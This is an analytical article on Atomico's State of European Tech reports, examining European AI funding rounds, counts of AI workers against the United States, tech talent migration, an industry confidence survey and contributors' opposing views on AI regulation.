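Atomico asked when billion-dollar AI rounds would begin in Europe. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) was still repeating Atomico's remark that there had been none. The following month, Wayve, a London company that develops software for self-driving cars, raised $1.05 billion.

Mistral has since passed the mark twice, in September 2025 and September 2026. Mistral (2026) described the €3 billion round as the largest equity fundraising ever by a European technology company. Reuters attributed to the company the narrower claim that the round was the largest by a privately owned European technology company.

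Atomico had wanted European investors to fill the gap, but they have only partly done so. The Japanese group SoftBank led Wayve's round. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, led Mistral's 2025 round, investing €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion in a deal that also made the two companies partners. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) lists the American firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst and Lightspeed among the other backers.

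Samsung led Mistral's 2026 round, with the American firm PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026) also lists BlackRock, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the French state investment bank Bpifrance as investors. European money has reached the largest AI rounds, but much of it has come from an industrial company and public funds rather than venture capital firms like Atomico.

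## Job titles and opinions: AI workers and confidence in Europe

Europe was far behind the United States in Atomico's funding figures but slightly ahead in its count of AI workers. In the print version's foreword, Atomico (2023) cited this lead in response to "fears that Europe is in danger of falling behind the US".

### How Atomico counted

Atomico counted AI workers by searching the job titles of 216 million professionals, probably supplied by Revelio Labs, the source of the edition's workforce data. The search covered common titles such as "AI Researcher" and "ML Engineer" (machine learning), and key phrases such as "Deep Learning" inside other titles. It included older titles as well as current ones, which matters for comparisons with 2014 because job titles change. Anyone with a matching title counted, whether they worked for a startup, a bank or a carmaker, and Atomico ran the same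 search in every country.

People often update their online profiles months after changing jobs, so the latest figures in such data are too low. Atomico corrected for this by comparing copies of the data from different dates. Suppose a copy from September 2022 showed 90 AI workers for that month, and a copy from a year later showed 100 for the same month. The first copy missed a tenth, so the newest copy probably misses a similar share. Atomico made this kind of adjustment to its data of 20 September 2023 and extrapolated from there, so the 2023 figure is a forecast. The note under the chart gives examples of the job titles but no full list or margin of error.

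| Version | Europe | United States | Europe's lead | Europe, per million people | United States, per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print foreword | 108,000 | 87,000 | 24% | 180 | 260 |
| Website | 120,000 | 112,000 | 7% | 200 | 334 |

The 87,000 figure corrects a misprint in the print version's foreword, and the last three columns are calculated. The same foreword gives a total of 108,000 for Europe, but a later chapter of the print version and the website both give more than 120,000.

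The American figure grew by 25,000 between the two forewords, about three times Europe's final lead of 8,000. Another revision of that size could have put the United States first.

### What the count measures

Atomico calls these workers "highly-skilled", but its search did not measure skill or seniority. A recent graduate with "ML Engineer" on a profile counts as much as the head of a research laboratory. The search can also miss people who work on AI under a general title, such as the many researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic called "member of technical staff". It could also undercount Europeans, since all of Atomico's examples are in English and many Europeans give their job titles in other languages. The lead is only 7%, so either problem could determine which region comes first.

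Population matters more, because Europe has roughly 600 million people even without Russia and Turkey, which Atomico excludes, while the United States has about 335 million. Per head, the United States had about 1.7 times as many AI workers by the website's figures, and 1.4 times as many by the print foreword's.

Atomico printed a comment next to the count from Julien Bek, a partner at the American venture capital firm Sequoia, who said that the concentration of AI specialists in Europe's overall talent pool was 30% higher than in the United States. The figure probably comes from Sequoia's *Atlas* (2023), a guide to engineers in 24 cities.

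Bek's figure is compatible with the lower number per head because it measures AI workers as a share of the talent pool, not of the population. If Europe had 7% more AI workers than the United States and they made up a 30% larger share of its talent pool, that pool would be about 18% smaller than the American one. Europe would then have far fewer technical workers per head, but a larger share of them would specialise in AI. This reconciliation is rough, since Sequoia and Atomico may not have counted the same people. Bek added that 70% of Europe's AI workforce held a master's degree or a doctorate, but gave no American figure for comparison.

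Atomico said that many of Europe's AI workers had American employers, naming Alphabet and Meta, but did not estimate how many. People who work in these companies' laboratories can also become European founders, as Mistral's founders did, though one successful company does not show how often that happens.

American employers also help explain the concentration that Bek described. According to fDi Intelligence, a magazine about foreign investment, Sequoia found the highest share of AI specialists in Dublin, where they made up 17% of software engineers. Sequoia attributed this partly to the presence of companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft. Local universities also contribute, and Sequoia's *A Talented Home for AI* singles out the University of Edinburgh.

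### Moves between Europe and the United States

Atomico also reported that Europe was gaining technology workers from the United States. According to Sifted, 8,400 had moved from the United States to Europe by 20 September 2023 that year, and 8,300 had moved the other way. The net gain was about 100 people in an industry that employed 2.3 million.

These figures cover everyone who joined a technology company, in any job, so they are of little use for tracking AI specialists. They also don't distinguish experienced researchers from new recruits. Atomico adjusted its country totals for late reporting, but its note on the balance with the United States mentions no such adjustment. If late updates had added just over 1% to the departures and nothing to the arrivals, the net gain would have disappeared.

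Atomico's wording varied. In the talent chapter, Atomico (2023) described the balance as "netting out slightly in the green". The website's foreword put Europe's gain of American talent at only "just" positive, but added that the figures could "finally put to bed" the belief that Europe was losing people to the United States. Wehmeier went further in an interview with The Next Web, calling a big European exodus a "myth" and saying that "the inverse is actually true". The figures support the first claim, at least for 2023, because arrivals matched departures, but not the second, which would require a big influx.

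Revelio Labs' *European Tech Attracts Global Talent* (2023) put Europe's net gain of workers from the rest of the world at more than 10,000, of which the United States contributed about 1%. India was the largest net source, followed by Brazil, while Europe lost workers to Canada and Australia. Revelio Labs nevertheless presented the net gain from the United States as a sign of how attractive European technology companies were, without mentioning how small it was.

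### How the press reported the talent figures

Atomico writes that Europe's total "just exceeds" the American one. The Next Web's *Europe has more AI talent than US, study finds* (2023) dropped the word "just" and left out the American employers. It also reported Atomico's tenfold growth as an increase of "a whopping 1,000%", although a tenfold rise is an increase of 900%.

CNBC (2023) called Europe "the top hub for global AI talent". Atomico had compared Europe only with the United States, and not with countries such as China and India, so its figures could not show where Europe ranked in the world. The word "hub" also fits poorly, because the workers are spread over dozens of countries with different languages and labour laws.

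The Recursive (2023), which covers technology in central and eastern Europe, kept the caveat about American employers. But it called Europe's pools of AI workers "the primary destination for founders and talent in the industry", a much stronger claim than Atomico's description of them as a "breeding ground" for founders.

### Later counts and other measures

Atomico's next two editions do not confirm the lead, and their figures are hard to compare with those of 2023.

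| Edition | Technology workers in Europe | AI workers | Balance with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.3 million | 120,000 in Europe, 112,000 in the United States | Gain of about 100 |
| 2024 | 3.5 million | 204,900 in four European countries | Loss of almost 500 technical workers in 2023 |
| 2025 | 4.6 million | No count in the opening chapters | Net loss |

*European tech in 2024* (Davies, 2024), published by Euronews, listed 60,000 AI roles in Britain, 50,600 in the Netherlands, 50,000 in Germany and 44,300 in France. Together these four countries had 70% more than Atomico had counted in all of Europe a year earlier. Hiring can hardly explain such a jump, so Atomico had probably changed its data or its definition. The reported ten-year growth in AI roles also fell from more than tenfold to sixfold, which suggests the same. The Dutch figure looks odd because it is slightly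 higher than Germany's, though the Netherlands has about a fifth of Germany's population.

Davies also reported that the United States had overtaken Europe in hiring for AI roles. The 2023 count covered people in jobs, not new hires, so this may mean that Europe had lost its lead in the number of AI workers, or only that American companies were hiring faster. In a foreword to the 2025 edition, the chief executive of HSBC Innovation Banking UK wrote that European AI talent was "just as active as the US's", a weaker claim than saying Europe had more of it.

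The counts exaggerate the growth in AI work, but some of it was real. The 2023 edition ranked fields by how many people joined companies in them in 2022, and AI was not in the top ten. A year later, Atomico (2024) ranked AI first and listed DeepL, Synthesia and the American companies OpenAI and Scale AI among those attracting the most people.

A broader definition gives a far larger total. The European Commission's *Shaping and strengthening European AI talent*, which presents a research consortium's study, includes people who use AI skills in other kinds of jobs. By this definition, AI talent more than doubled between 2016 and 2023, to 0.41% of the EU's workforce. The EU has roughly 200 million people in work, so that would be about 800,000 people, nearly seven times Atomico's total, even though Atomico covers more countries.

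The later migration figures are less favourable to Europe. The loss of almost 500 people in 2023 covers only technical workers, perhaps a narrower group than the one used for the gain of 100, so both figures may be right. But Sifted's *Europe’s tech talent inflow collapses amid anti-immigration push* (2025) reports, citing the 2025 edition, that Europe was losing more technology workers to the United States than it gained. Its net gain from all countries halved from 52,000 in 2022 to 26,000 in 2024, and was close to zero among senior professionals. Atomico traced about 1,000 professionals who had left Europe for large technology companies such as Amazon and Meta.

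The American net gain also fell over the same two years, from 48,000 to 29,000, so some of the decline was not specific to Europe. The totals also depend on how many workers Atomico tracks. The 2024 edition gave the European technology workforce as 3.5 million. The 2025 edition gave 4.6 million after growth of 4%, which implies about 4.4 million a year earlier. Changes within one edition are therefore safer to use than differences between editions.

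### The confidence survey

Atomico asked people in the industry how confident they were that Europe could build global leaders in AI. Half were confident and 28% were pessimistic, which leaves about 22% neutral. Founders were slightly less likely than other respondents to be optimistic.

The survey as a whole had more than 4,100 respondents, including founders, investors and employees. They were not a random sample, and the large number of responses does not correct for that. The margin of error for a random sample of this size, about 1.5 percentage points, therefore does not apply here.

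The most likely bias is towards optimism, since many respondents had staked their careers or money on European technology. The 28% is more informative than the 50% because it shows doubt that Europe could produce leading AI companies even within a group that had a stake in the industry. The founders' lower confidence may reflect their experience of building companies in Europe, or simply a bad year for raising money. In the same survey, 80% of founders and senior managers said fundraising had become harder.

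The question also didn't define "global leaders" or set a date by which they should emerge. Someone thinking of a specialist such as DeepL could reasonably be confident, while someone thinking of a rival to OpenAI could be pessimistic, without the two disagreeing about any company. The answers describe the industry's mood in 2023 and can't serve as a forecast.

A year later Atomico asked respondents to name a company that represented Europe's growth over the past decade. More than 90 people, about 4% of those who answered, chose Mistral, which was then little more than a year old. By comparison, 26% chose Spotify.

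### Contributors' views on regulation

The edition came out less than two weeks before EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. The law places stricter duties on AI systems that pose greater risks. Atomico printed short comments from contributors with opposing opinions about regulation, but the comments included no evidence about the effects of particular rules.

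In its foreword, the conference organiser Slush argued that rules promoting ethics and safety are essential because competition drives technological innovation. It wrote that Europe had already taken the lead on regulation and might set the standard for decades.

Nathan Benaich, founder of the AI investment firm Air Street Capital, saw that lead as a danger. "Regulating AI isn't like regulating Airbus," he wrote in a comment published by Atomico. He argued that large-scale legislation would slow progress and strengthen "a small clique of US tech companies". He did not explain how, but the usual argument is that a large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more sales than a startup can. Benaich wanted governments to judge risks case by case, provide cloud computing for startups, make venture funds easier to set up, and get universities to change the terms on which researchers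 start companies.

Matt Clifford agreed that broad rules written in advance often fail, but saw a larger role for the state in safety. Clifford had co-founded the startup investor Entrepreneur First and represented the British prime minister at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit. In a comment published by Atomico, Clifford wrote that regulation goes wrong when policymakers "try to predict the future", and that governments should first build the expertise to understand what AI systems can do, as Britain was doing with its AI Safety Institute.

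Slush and Clifford both wanted governments to work on safety, but disagreed about whether governments knew enough to legislate. Clifford's approach avoids rules that soon go out of date, but testing a system does not by itself require a company to fix the problems found. Benaich's main concern was who would bear the cost. None of the three was neutral, since Benaich and Clifford invested in companies that new rules might affect, Clifford was also praising the policy of a government he represented, and Slush depends on startups and investors for its audience.

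Atomico later moved closer to Benaich's position. The tenth edition of its *State of European Tech* (2024) listed concerns over the AI Act among the reasons for a flat mood in the industry. In *State of European Tech 2025* (2025), Atomico's chief executive, Niklas Zennström, named "over regulation" as one of Europe's core problems, although the firm's foreword still called for "the right guardrails at speed". Amazon Web Services, by then a sponsor, praised Europe's influence on global AI standards in its own foreword and promoted a cloud service that would operate under EU law.
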